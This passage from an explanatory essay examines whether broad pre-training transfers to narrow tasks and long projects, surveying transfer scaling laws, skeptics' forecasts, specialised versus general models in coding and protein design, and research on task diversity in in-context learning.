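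Senior figures in the industry disagree about how hard continual learning is. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel on Patel's podcast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

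### Skills that developers paid for

Patel's complaint that laboratories teach models office software one program at a time draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean any improvement that extra computing power doesn't explain. Millidge thinks most of this progress in recent years came from better data, where "better" largely means closer to the tasks people test models on. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls the term a bit of a misnomer, since it covers better data as well as better algorithms.

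Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). Their designs are nearly identical, but Qwen3 scores far higher on benchmarks. Llama 2 was trained mostly on miscellaneous web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. In Millidge's analogy, a child drilled for an exam since birth will beat an equally gifted child from the jungle. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark covers those.

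Much of the new data comes from people. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of that came from large AI laboratories. Doctors and scientists write questions, sample answers and the reasoning that connects them. Millidge likens this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists wrote down their knowledge as explicit rules. Millidge argues that if models need this much help, they probably lack the core ability to learn that a general intelligence would have.

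Millidge admits to having little detailed evidence, and the comparison has a weakness, because Qwen3's training data was larger as well as better aimed. Millidge suggests a cleaner test, in which researchers would train a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year, using the same amount of computing, to see whether the design or the data matters more. That would measure the value of the data, but to find out whether the resulting skills are narrow, researchers would also have to test the models on something neither dataset was meant to teach.

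Patel adds that most jobs require skills that nobody could train a model for in advance. At a dinner, a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point that a human assistant is valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. He says robotics has the same problem, since developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry, while a person can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice.

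Patel answers two objections. The first is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than teaching it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. The second is that laboratories need only build an AI good enough at research to discover a better way of learning. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. Patel also asks why a laboratory with that plan would bother to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. A laboratory could have that plan and still teach this skill because slides bring in money now.

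One of Patel's podcast guests disputed the importance of paid experts, estimating that AI progress would slow by less than 25% if each company's spending on human-made data stayed at about $100 million a year. Anthropic didn't seem to be hiring large numbers of mathematicians or security specialists to label data, yet its models kept improving in both fields. AI systems can also produce much of the new training data themselves. If this is right, benchmark gains may still depend on targeted data, but developers would no longer have to buy it from experts in each profession.

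*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the claim that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages will slow the automation of work but won't stop it from accelerating.

### Whether prediction is the wrong way to start

Han and colleagues trace the problem to pre-training. A model can often predict the next word from surface patterns, without learning the process that produced the text. In a list of sums such as "5+3=8; 2+1=3", it may learn which symbol tends to follow which and never learn to add. RL then starts with a model that relies on these patterns, and may be unable to change that.

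To separate reasoning from memory, the study tested models on easy programming exercises in two obscure languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, including ones that move along a row of cells and add or subtract one from the number in a cell. To print "hi", a program has to bring a cell to 104, the code for "h", print it, add one and print again. In Befunge, the program is a grid of characters, and the computer can move through it in any direction. The prompt explained each language's rules in full and included worked examples. The table gives the percentage of programs that were correct. For the printing tasks, the prompt included ten examples.

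| Model | Brainfuck: print two letters | Brainfuck: sort five items | Brainfuck: copy five characters | Befunge: print two letters | Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | Befunge: factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 0 | 9 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
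| o1 | 65 | 1 | 95 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

These models could easily sort a list in Python, so knowing an algorithm in one language did not let them write it in another. But the Brainfuck results for OpenAI's o1 are evidence against part of the explanation. After ordinary pre-training and extensive RL, o1 wrote correct copying programs 95% of the time, while no other model got above 9%. Han and colleagues accept that RL probably helped. If so, RL after pre-training can make reasoning less dependent on familiar settings, at least on some tasks. The exercises require careful counting as well as an understanding of algorithms, all six models date from 2024, and there is no comparison with human programmers who had just read the same instructions.

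Han and colleagues also trained two programs to play Go on a nine-by-nine board. One learned from the games of top players before RL, and the other used RL from the start. They concluded that imitation had restricted what the first program went on to explore. Han and colleagues agree that RL from scratch is infeasible for language, where a model chooses among some 40,000 tokens at each step. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use only a few symbols, enlarging the vocabulary gradually, and giving the model a short context window with a separate memory for facts. This proposal raises the same question about transfer, namely whether reasoning learned on such tasks would carry over to ordinary language.

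Byrnes expects a bigger break with current methods. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that the human brain has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack, and that researchers are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. The brain shows that some algorithm can found companies and invent new sciences, but that doesn't rule out language models doing the same. In the post, Byrnes deliberately doesn't defend the claim that they can't.

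### A head start from evolution

One forum commenter argues that an AI may need thousands of long training tasks even though people attempt ten-year projects without practising many first, because people were prepared for them by evolution. In the commenter's view, ancestors who could stick to a distant goal left more descendants, so people inherit an instinctive grasp of how to do it. Language models have to reconstruct this from text, which contains few good records of long projects. The commenter also regards intelligence and carrying out long plans as fairly separate abilities, and thinks current training supplies mainly intelligence.

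Byrnes's account of the brain suggests a reply, although Byrnes is not optimistic about language models. The human genome is small. Its roughly three billion letters would fit in 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution also had little time to change us after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same basic brain invented farming and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to life on the savannah. Evolution can't have supplied detailed instructions for projects like these, so most of the skill must come from learning.

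This reply doesn't refute the argument, because a useful inheritance might be small. Boredom with repeated failure, worry about unfinished work and a desire for respect would all help someone persist for a year, and none of them need take up much of the genome. But if what models lack is that small, RL might supply it too, provided developers can find tasks that reward persistence.

### What the sceptics predicted

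Several of these authors made predictions that other people can check.

Ruthenis, on 5 March 2025:

- GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. By "GPT-5" Ruthenis meant a model about 100 times the scale of GPT-4, whatever product OpenAI gave the name to. The pattern would continue with models 1,000 and 10,000 times that scale, which OpenAI might train by 2029.
- AI would probably beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, though it might take years.
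- RL would make models reliable in fixed settings but would not generalise meaningfully beyond fields where answers are easy to check.
- By the 2030s language models would be very useful tools, but current methods would not have produced general AI, broad autonomous agents or AI engineers who could do the work of ten people unaided.
- Somebody would find a different approach that leads to general AI, at a rough guess in 5 to 15 years.

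Ruthenis made one explicit exception. If AI "solved" mathematics, which Ruthenis did not expect, the rest of the predictions might no longer hold.

Byrnes, in June 2025 and March 2026:

- Language models will never be able to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to revenue of $1 billion a year with no human intervention.
- General AI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, by a different method.
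- A model trained without linear algebra will fail to build on it from textbooks in its context window.

Patel, on 2 December 2025:

- Laboratories would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning and that counted as progress towards it. Learning on the job as well as people do might take another 5 to 10 years.
- By 2030 models would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but would not have automated all knowledge work.
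- General AI, which Patel defines as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, would arrive within a decade or two.

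## How much broad pre-training helps on a narrow task

Sceptics and optimists agree that a model learns a narrow task faster after broad pre-training. Researchers can measure this benefit, usually by how much task data the pre-training saves. If a pre-trained model needs 100 examples to learn what a model without pre-training learns from 10,000, the pre-training saved 9,900 examples.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, turned this idea into a formula. They measured how much training on English text helps a model predict Python code from public repositories. Some models learned Python from scratch, starting with random weights. Others first trained on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. The rest first trained on an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages, such as C and Java. The amount of Python and the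 size of the models each varied by a factor of about 10,000.

### Measuring transfer in characters of Python

Suppose a pre-trained model reaches a certain accuracy at predicting Python after fine-tuning on 1 million characters, and a from-scratch model of the same size needs 50 million to get there. The difference, 49 million characters, is the effective data transferred. Hernandez and colleagues found that when Python is scarce, this quantity follows a simple law:

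D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning data, in characters.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of words.
- k is a constant that sets the overall amount of transfer.
- α determines how quickly transfer grows as the fine-tuning data grows.
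- β determines how quickly transfer grows as the model grows.

Pre-training on text gave k = 19,000 and α = 0.18, and pre-training on the mixture of text and code gave k = 210,000 and α = 0.096. β was 0.38 in both cases. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a smaller α means the pre-training data is closer to the task. With a very small α, the model gets nearly all the transfer after seeing only a little Python.

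For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, roughly the length of a 10,000-line program, the text coefficients give 300,000^0.18 ≈ 9.7 and 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 774. Multiplying these together and by 19,000 gives a D_T of about 142 million characters, some 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues use the same example and read a ratio of roughly 1,000 off their graph. The law is a single fit to many models, so it can easily be wrong by a factor of two at any one point.

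By this measure, about 170 characters of ordinary text helped as much as one character of Python, but text is so plentiful that pre-training on it is still very worthwhile.

The benefit of pre-training shrinks as the amount of task data grows. The table applies both sets of coefficients to the same 40-million-parameter model, and its multiplier is D_T divided by D_F.

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | D_T from text | Multiplier | D_T from text and other code | Multiplier |
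|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 | 546 million | 1,820 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 | 681 million | 227 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 | 849 million | 28 |

D_T rises down the table, but much more slowly than D_F. The text multiplier is proportional to 1/D_F^0.82, so ten times as much Python divides it by 6.6. The table can't be extended indefinitely, because the law holds only when data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues define scarce as at most a tenth of the Python the model would need to reach 99% of its performance with an unlimited supply.

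Larger models transfer more. With text pre-training, making a model ten times larger increases transfer about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data. When the amount of Python data was small and fixed, models trained from scratch soon stopped improving as they got larger, while pre-trained models kept improving. This supports Branwen's view that scale and broad data work together.

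Adding other programming languages to the pre-training text helped less than one might expect, given that someone who knows Java and C can pick up Python in a week or two. In the example with 300,000 characters, the mixture transferred less than four times as much as plain text. Even with no Python to fine-tune on, the advantage was only about tenfold, and Hernandez and colleagues had expected more. They concluded that developers should train on the task's own data whenever they can get enough of it.

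Some of the apparent transfer may have come from Python in the "English" text, since programmers post code on ordinary web pages. The larger models predicted Python about as well as if 0.3% of the text had been Python. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by adding that much Python to the text. If the text had already contained 0.3%, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python. The effective amount rose by a factor of 4.5, which suggests that the original text contained much less than 0.3% Python and that most of the benefit was real transfer.

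Hernandez and colleagues also applied the law to a model the size of GPT-3. They estimated that pre-training on text alone would be worth 370 million characters of Python, and that a 300-character example would multiply this by 2.8. This may partly explain why GPT-3 did better with a few examples in its prompt. But they were extrapolating to a model a hundred times larger than any they trained, and they treated an example in a prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning data. They also tested only the prediction of code, so their results don't show that the same law holds for RL, let alone for projects that last months.

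### Where pre-training stops helping

Pre-training can make a model worse at a narrow task. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest models, with around a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch if there were more than about 100 million characters of Python to train on. The pre-trained versions never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size could usefully learn from. They call this "ossification" and compare it to sport, where someone who starts young has no bad habits to unlearn. They add that better training settings might have solved the problem and that large models might not have it.

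Later work found something similar in much larger models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that a model pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did slightly worse after fine-tuning than the same model stopped at 2.3 trillion, even though the extra data was ordinary web text, which one would expect to help. Training settings also matter. One of them, weight decay, pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that, among nine versions of a billion-parameter model, those with more weight decay learned better from fine-tuning. The version that best predicted its pre-training data was not always the best after fine-tuning, so a developer who judges base models only by prediction error may choose the wrong one.

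Poorly matched data causes a different problem. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pre-trained 3-billion-parameter models on various combinations of English, French, German and Romanian, then fine-tuned them to translate. They scored the translations with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences each one shares with a human translation.

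More pre-training data steadily improved translation from English into French when the data was half English and half French. When it was all English, the BLEU score rose at first but then fluctuated and sometimes fell. Pre-training on German alone or Romanian alone had the same problem, while French alone worked almost as well as the equal mixture, perhaps because the model has to write French but only read English. Poorly matched data can still help, though. For translation into German, even models pre-trained on French alone or Romanian alone improved steadily with more data.

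The models' prediction error on the translation data kept improving even while BLEU fell. Effective data transferred is based on prediction error, so it could have shown a steady gain while the translations got worse. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined existing data on how task scores change as prediction improves. They found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

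Isik and colleagues also confirmed that the benefit disappears when the task has plenty of its own data. Models that had 21 billion tokens of English–French translations to learn from gained little or nothing from pre-training.

### What unlimited pre-training would leave

The law for Python doesn't tell a developer what would happen if pre-training continued forever. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, addressed this question while at Epoch AI, before co-writing Mechanize's forecast about RL. Barnett used a formula from earlier work on images:

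L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

Here L is the model's error on the new data after fine-tuning, p is the number of pre-training steps, and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the error that no model could remove, because some of the data is unpredictable. A, α and β are constants fitted to each dataset, and this α and β are unrelated to those in the law for Python.

As p grows, A · p^−α shrinks towards zero, but G stays the same. G is the "transfer gap", the error that would be left for fine-tuning to reduce even after unlimited pre-training. Barnett loosely describes it as the maximum benefit of pre-training, which can mislead because a smaller gap means better transfer.

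Barnett took a model with 2.8 billion parameters at 15 points in its pre-training and fine-tuned it on small samples from five datasets.

| Dataset | Transfer gap (G) | Unavoidable error (E) |
|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 2.68 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Biographies from an invented world | 2.57 | 0.54 |

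With 1,000 tokens of fine-tuning data and unlimited pre-training, the formula predicts that the model's error on the mathematics papers would be 0.11 above the unavoidable minimum. On the invented biographies, the excess would be 1.10, ten times as much, and halving it would take about 280 times as much fine-tuning data. More pre-training would hardly help, because the pre-training term for the biographies had already fallen to about 0.05 by the model's last step (143,000), compared with a gap of 2.57.

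This gives some support to the sceptics' point about local knowledge. Pre-training on web text can't teach a model who governs a city that GPT-3.5 has just invented. But the biographies are an extreme case, and a person would also have to be told these facts.

The cat genome has a small gap, even though one wouldn't expect a language model to know much about cat DNA. Barnett's explanation is that most of the sequence is unpredictable to the model, so there is little for it to learn. A list of random digits would have a small gap for the same reason. A small gap is therefore evidence that broad pre-training helps only if the data contains plenty to learn.

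These figures come from one fairly small model, and the largest fine-tuning samples had 1,100 tokens, less than two pages of text. Barnett thinks larger models may have smaller gaps, which would fit the Python results, but did not test this.

### Measurements since 2025

Researchers have measured transfer in several other fields, and the benefit varies widely. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fitted a law like the one for Python to heartbeat recordings. Pre-training reduced the amount of data needed on all six tasks, but the relative reduction tended to be larger for smaller models, the opposite of the Python result. Applying the Python value of β to anything else is therefore risky.

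The finding that the benefit disappears as task data accumulates seems more dependable. *CENTILE* (2026) describes a model of the event records that computer systems produce. With only six hours of records, three versions trained from scratch, differing only in their random starting weights, gave average slowdowns for computing jobs ranging from 36.7 to 124.5. Pre-training on records from a different kind of system made the results reliable. Pre-training made little difference with two days of records and none with seven.

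At the other extreme, a model may not learn the task at all without pre-training. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) trained models to copy demonstrations of annotation work, then gave them a new shape-matching task. The pre-trained model reached 69.5% accuracy after 1,000 training steps and 77.7% after 5,000, while the same model trained from scratch was still at 0%. This gain can't be expressed as a multiplier, although the from-scratch model might have started to learn with a much larger set of examples.

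Transfer can also be negative. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) studies models trained on several types of data at once, such as text and images. If a formula for the effective amount of one type of data simply adds the contributions of every type, a large amount of unhelpful data can make the result negative. The paper therefore uses an exponential, which allows for severe interference but never falls below zero.

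Developers can use such measurements to decide what to train on. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) measured how much training on each type of medical scan helped with the others, and gave more of the training budget to types that benefited little from the others. At one budget, this plan's average error was 0.0451, compared with 0.0799 for a plan that ignored these effects.

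### General and specialised systems

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on a mixture that was about half financial text. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, researchers found that OpenAI's general model GPT-4 did better on several of those tasks. This shows that a bigger general model can overtake an expensive specialised one within a year. But GPT-4 had far more training, so the result doesn't show that financial text was a poor choice for a model of BloombergGPT's size.

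In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI made a similar comparison on programming contests. It adapted its reasoning model o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The specialised version, o1-ioi, had extra RL on programming problems and a strategy that engineers designed by hand. For each part of a problem, it wrote 10,000 programs, grouped those that behaved alike, and ranked the groups to choose what to submit.

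Specialising raised the model's rating on the contest site CodeForces from 1673 to 2214, better than 98% of competitors. But OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2724 without the hand-designed strategy. On the 2024 olympiad problems, with the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points and o3 scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal. o3 had also learned some checks of its own, such as writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of a faster one.

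This is good evidence that learned strategies can beat hand-designed ones. It is weaker evidence that broad training helps, because o3 also had more RL than o1-ioi, and some of that was probably on programming. o3 is "general" in the sense that nobody tailored it to one contest, but it may still have had a lot of practice at contest problems.

A weak model evidently gains much more from specialising than a strong one. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of NVIDIA's models on solutions to contest problems. With one attempt per problem on the 2025 olympiad, the small model's score rose from 21.7% to 48.5% after fine-tuning and some RL, while the large one's rose from 45.5% to 50.7% after fine-tuning alone. GLM-5.2, a general Chinese model, scored 66.0% with no such preparation.

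Even so, the best result came from a specialised system. During the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues ran a version of their large model that wrote thousands of candidate programs and used the scores from each round of submissions to improve the next. It scored 535.4 out of 600, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27. But much of what it learned came from solutions written by GLM-5.2, a general model. Ficek and colleagues report no score for GLM-5.2 under the same procedure, which would be the fairest comparison.

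Proteins are a harder test of breadth because they have little to do with ordinary text. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general models could design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that on tasks that required building a protein around a given fragment, 43.7% of designs by an unreleased OpenAI model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for the specialised program RFdiffusion. On tasks that specified a protein's overall shape, the model scored 18.9%, compared with 17.1% for Proteina, another specialised program.

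In the laboratory, 35 of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to their targets. However, a specialised program had turned GPT-6.2's shapes into sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and other programs had helped choose which candidates to make. RFdiffusion's developers had reported higher success rates, but the two studies may have chosen candidates or defined success differently.

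General models are improving quickly but remain far behind specialised ones at predicting the complete shape of a protein from its sequence. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) reports scores of 0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2, 0.38 for the unreleased model and 0.93 for the specialised ESMFold2, where 1 means a perfect match. Biologists have determined the shapes of a great many proteins, so specialised programs have plenty of examples to learn from. The experiments on Python and translation found that broad pre-training adds least when such examples are plentiful.

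It is also unclear how much of GPT-6's ability comes from breadth. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what biological data it used in training, and HeadTopics notes that this makes it hard to tell memorisation from skill at new problems. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for known binding proteins, and 123 of them worked. Of these, 38 matched the original sequence at only 30% to 50% of positions, which is some evidence against pure memorisation. But a model's ability to go well beyond its examples can still come from a large, carefully chosen collection of protein data rather than from breadth.

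The choice between general and specialised systems may matter less in practice than it seems, because a general model can operate specialised ones. In an Anthropic experiment in August 2026, Claude produced working protein binders for 14 of 15 targets. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude did this by running programs that protein designers already use, with a prompt of about 30,000 tokens explaining how to manage such a project. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*, reports that the structural biologist Martin Pačesa expects specialised models to keep their advantage on most individual tasks. OpenAI still builds specialised models such as GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that beat the general GPT-5.4 on only six of eleven tasks in a test of laboratory research skills,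 according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

### From Wikipedia to controlling a robot

Pre-training on text can also help with tasks that are much less related to text than Python or proteins are. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) took models that had learned to predict text, including GPT-2, and trained them on recorded attempts at video games and control tasks, such as making a simulated robot run. "Offline" means that the model learns from recordings and doesn't try things out for itself. Pre-training on text made this learning three to six times faster and led to better results.

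The models can't have learned from Wikipedia how hard to bend a robot's knee. This could suggest that they learned something very general from language, perhaps how to follow a long chain of events or how one step leads to another. If so, it would be some evidence that training on text can teach planning.

A later study makes that explanation much less likely. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced the text with meaningless sequences of symbols. Some came from a Markov chain, a process that picks each symbol at random based only on the one before it. These sequences contain no facts, stories or people with goals, yet pre-training on them helped at least as much as pre-training on language.

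Much of the benefit in Reid's experiment therefore probably had nothing to do with the text's content. Random weights are a bad starting point, and almost any practice at predicting sequences may give a network a better one. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) similarly found that models first trained on the output of random computations later learned to predict Wikipedia and Linux source code faster than models that started from scratch, although more careful training might have closed the gap.

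This can't be the whole explanation for transfer. Adding other programming languages to the text made pre-training several times more valuable for Python, and French helped with writing French where Romanian did not, so content matters when the pre-training data is related to the task. But comparing a pre-trained model with one trained from scratch doesn't show how much of the benefit came from what it learned from the text and how much came from a better starting point. That requires a third model, pre-trained on meaningless sequences. If pre-training on web text makes a model quicker to learn long projects, only its lead over the third model is evidence that it learned about planning from the text.

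## Whether broad data teaches general methods or many separate ones

A language model that does well on an unfamiliar task may have learned a method that works on any task of that kind, or so many narrow methods that one of them usually fits. Similarly, a taxi driver can get around a city by understanding how its streets connect or by memorising several thousand routes, and passengers may not notice the difference until a bridge closes. For language models, the difference matters most if, as Ruthenis argues, long projects gradually become unlike anything a model has memorised.

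### How much variety it takes to stop memorising

Branwen argued that when data is varied enough, a general method becomes the easiest way to predict it. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a problem simple enough for them to calculate exactly what a perfect memoriser and a perfect generaliser would answer.

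The problem resembles working out a shop's prices for eight kinds of fruit from receipts that show only the quantities and the total. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w, which turns an input x into an output y:

y = w · x + noise

The dot means that each number in w multiplies the matching number in x, and the results are added up. A small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, sees up to 16 inputs in a row and has to predict the output for each from the examples before it. During training it meets only M different lists. Two strategies are possible:

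- The memoriser knows all M lists and averages them, giving list i a weight proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wᵢ · x)² / 2σ²). The sum runs over the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Lists that fit the examples badly get almost no weight.
- The generaliser ignores the lists from training and calculates w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y hold the examples and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line through noisy points, and it works equally well on lists nobody has seen before.

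With up to about 64 lists, training produced a memoriser, as one would expect, since the memoriser makes the best possible predictions on the training tasks. These models did badly on new lists. With more lists, the models became more like the generaliser, even though this made their predictions on the training tasks slightly worse than the memoriser's. With 32,768 lists, they did about as well as ridge regression on new ones.

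When the number of lists was somewhat below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, training a model on more examples of the same lists made it worse at new ones, while above the threshold it made the model better at them. Having seen too little of each list doesn't explain this, because a standard run contained 128 million sequences, so even a model with 32,768 lists saw each one nearly 4,000 times.

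When Raventós and colleagues made the lists 16 and then 32 numbers long, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, even though the number of lists needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. This makes it more plausible that the web is varied enough, since no dataset could contain a fixed share of all possible tasks. But making a small model deeper raised its threshold, probably because it had more room to memorise, so a larger model may need more varied data to become general.

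*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. One experiment uses urns that contain balls of several colours in different proportions. A memoriser works out which of the training urns the balls are coming from, while a generaliser just counts the colours drawn so far. If there are eight colours and five of the first 12 balls were red, the generaliser gives the next ball a (5 + 1)/(12 + 8) = 30% chance of being red. Memorising gets more complicated with each additional training urn, but counting does not.

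This also explains why a model can learn a general method and then lose it. With a moderate number of urns, models counted at first, then switched to memorising as training continued, because the gain in accuracy eventually outweighed the extra complexity. Adding urns delayed the switch more than proportionally. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the same sequence mathematically for documents on a limited number of topics. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds two thresholds in the number of tasks. Above the first, the general method forms before the model has time to memorise. Above the second, the model probably doesn't have room to store all the tasks, so more training can't make it switch to memorising.

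Other kinds of variety matter besides the number of tasks. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained models to label handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each prompt showed eight characters with their labels and then a ninth to identify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels. Chan and colleagues then tested the models on two new characters with randomly chosen labels, which the models could learn only from the prompt.

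Models learned from the prompt only if the training data contained many different characters and was "bursty", Chan and colleagues' term for data in which the same character often appears several times in one prompt. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 helped, and so did giving each character several possible labels. Most of these changes made models worse at remembering the fixed labels. But a model could do both if a few characters were very common and most were rare, in about the same proportions as words in many languages. Ordinary text has all of these properties. For example, a minor figure's name may appear 40 times in one novel and nowhere else, so learning about her from earlier pages helps a model predict later ones.

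These experiments show that training on prediction can produce a general method even when memorising would score better. However, the new tasks always closely resembled the old ones, and no model learned to count balls by learning fruit prices. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the threshold persists when the training tasks follow a pattern instead of being spread evenly, and that it doesn't depend on which tasks are used for testing. Kwon (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, measures variety by the number of separate directions the training tasks cover together, and uses this to explain why models appear to generalise beyond their training data. If variety helps in this way, a task that combines directions covered in training is less new than it appears.

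Nobody knows how to apply the threshold to web text because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it isn't clear how to divide text into tasks, let alone count them. Web text may have enough variety for arithmetic and translation but too little for running a three-month project, since few complete records of such projects exist.

### Which documents teach a model to reason

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looked for general methods in real language models by examining which training documents their answers depended on. The study used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from their pre-training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions that required simple mathematics, such as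 the slope of a line between two points.

To measure a document's influence exactly, they would have had to remove it and train the model again, 5 million times over. Instead they estimated the effect with a formula:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its error on document x, and f(θ) measures how well it predicts the answer. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the weights has the greatest effect, and H describes how the training error curves around the current weights. Roughly, a document is highly influential if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. As a check, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy dropped significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

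The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger one's. For mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for those questions tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, with a formula or a piece of code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, whereas each factual question depended on its own set of documents. The models also relied less on any single document when they reasoned than when they answered factual questions.

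This is good evidence that the models weren't just looking up answers. But Ruis and colleagues found this shared influence between questions of the same type. A model that learns to calculate slopes from documents about slopes can do it for any pair of points, but it could still need a separate method for every other kind of problem. Code was influential for all the mathematical tasks, which led Ruis and colleagues to ask whether some kinds of data teach several tasks at once.

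Later researchers looked for such data by training models on the output of simple algorithms. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that different kinds of this data improved different skills, and that the useful knowledge lay in separable parts of the network. That seems more like a set of separate skills than a single ability to reason. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a broader benefit from training first on abstract data, which made up only about 0.1% to 0.3% of the total but improved later training on ordinary language, code and mathematics. Like the benefit of meaningless sequences for robot control, this suggests that some of what transfers is very general but also very basic.

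### Othello boards and planets

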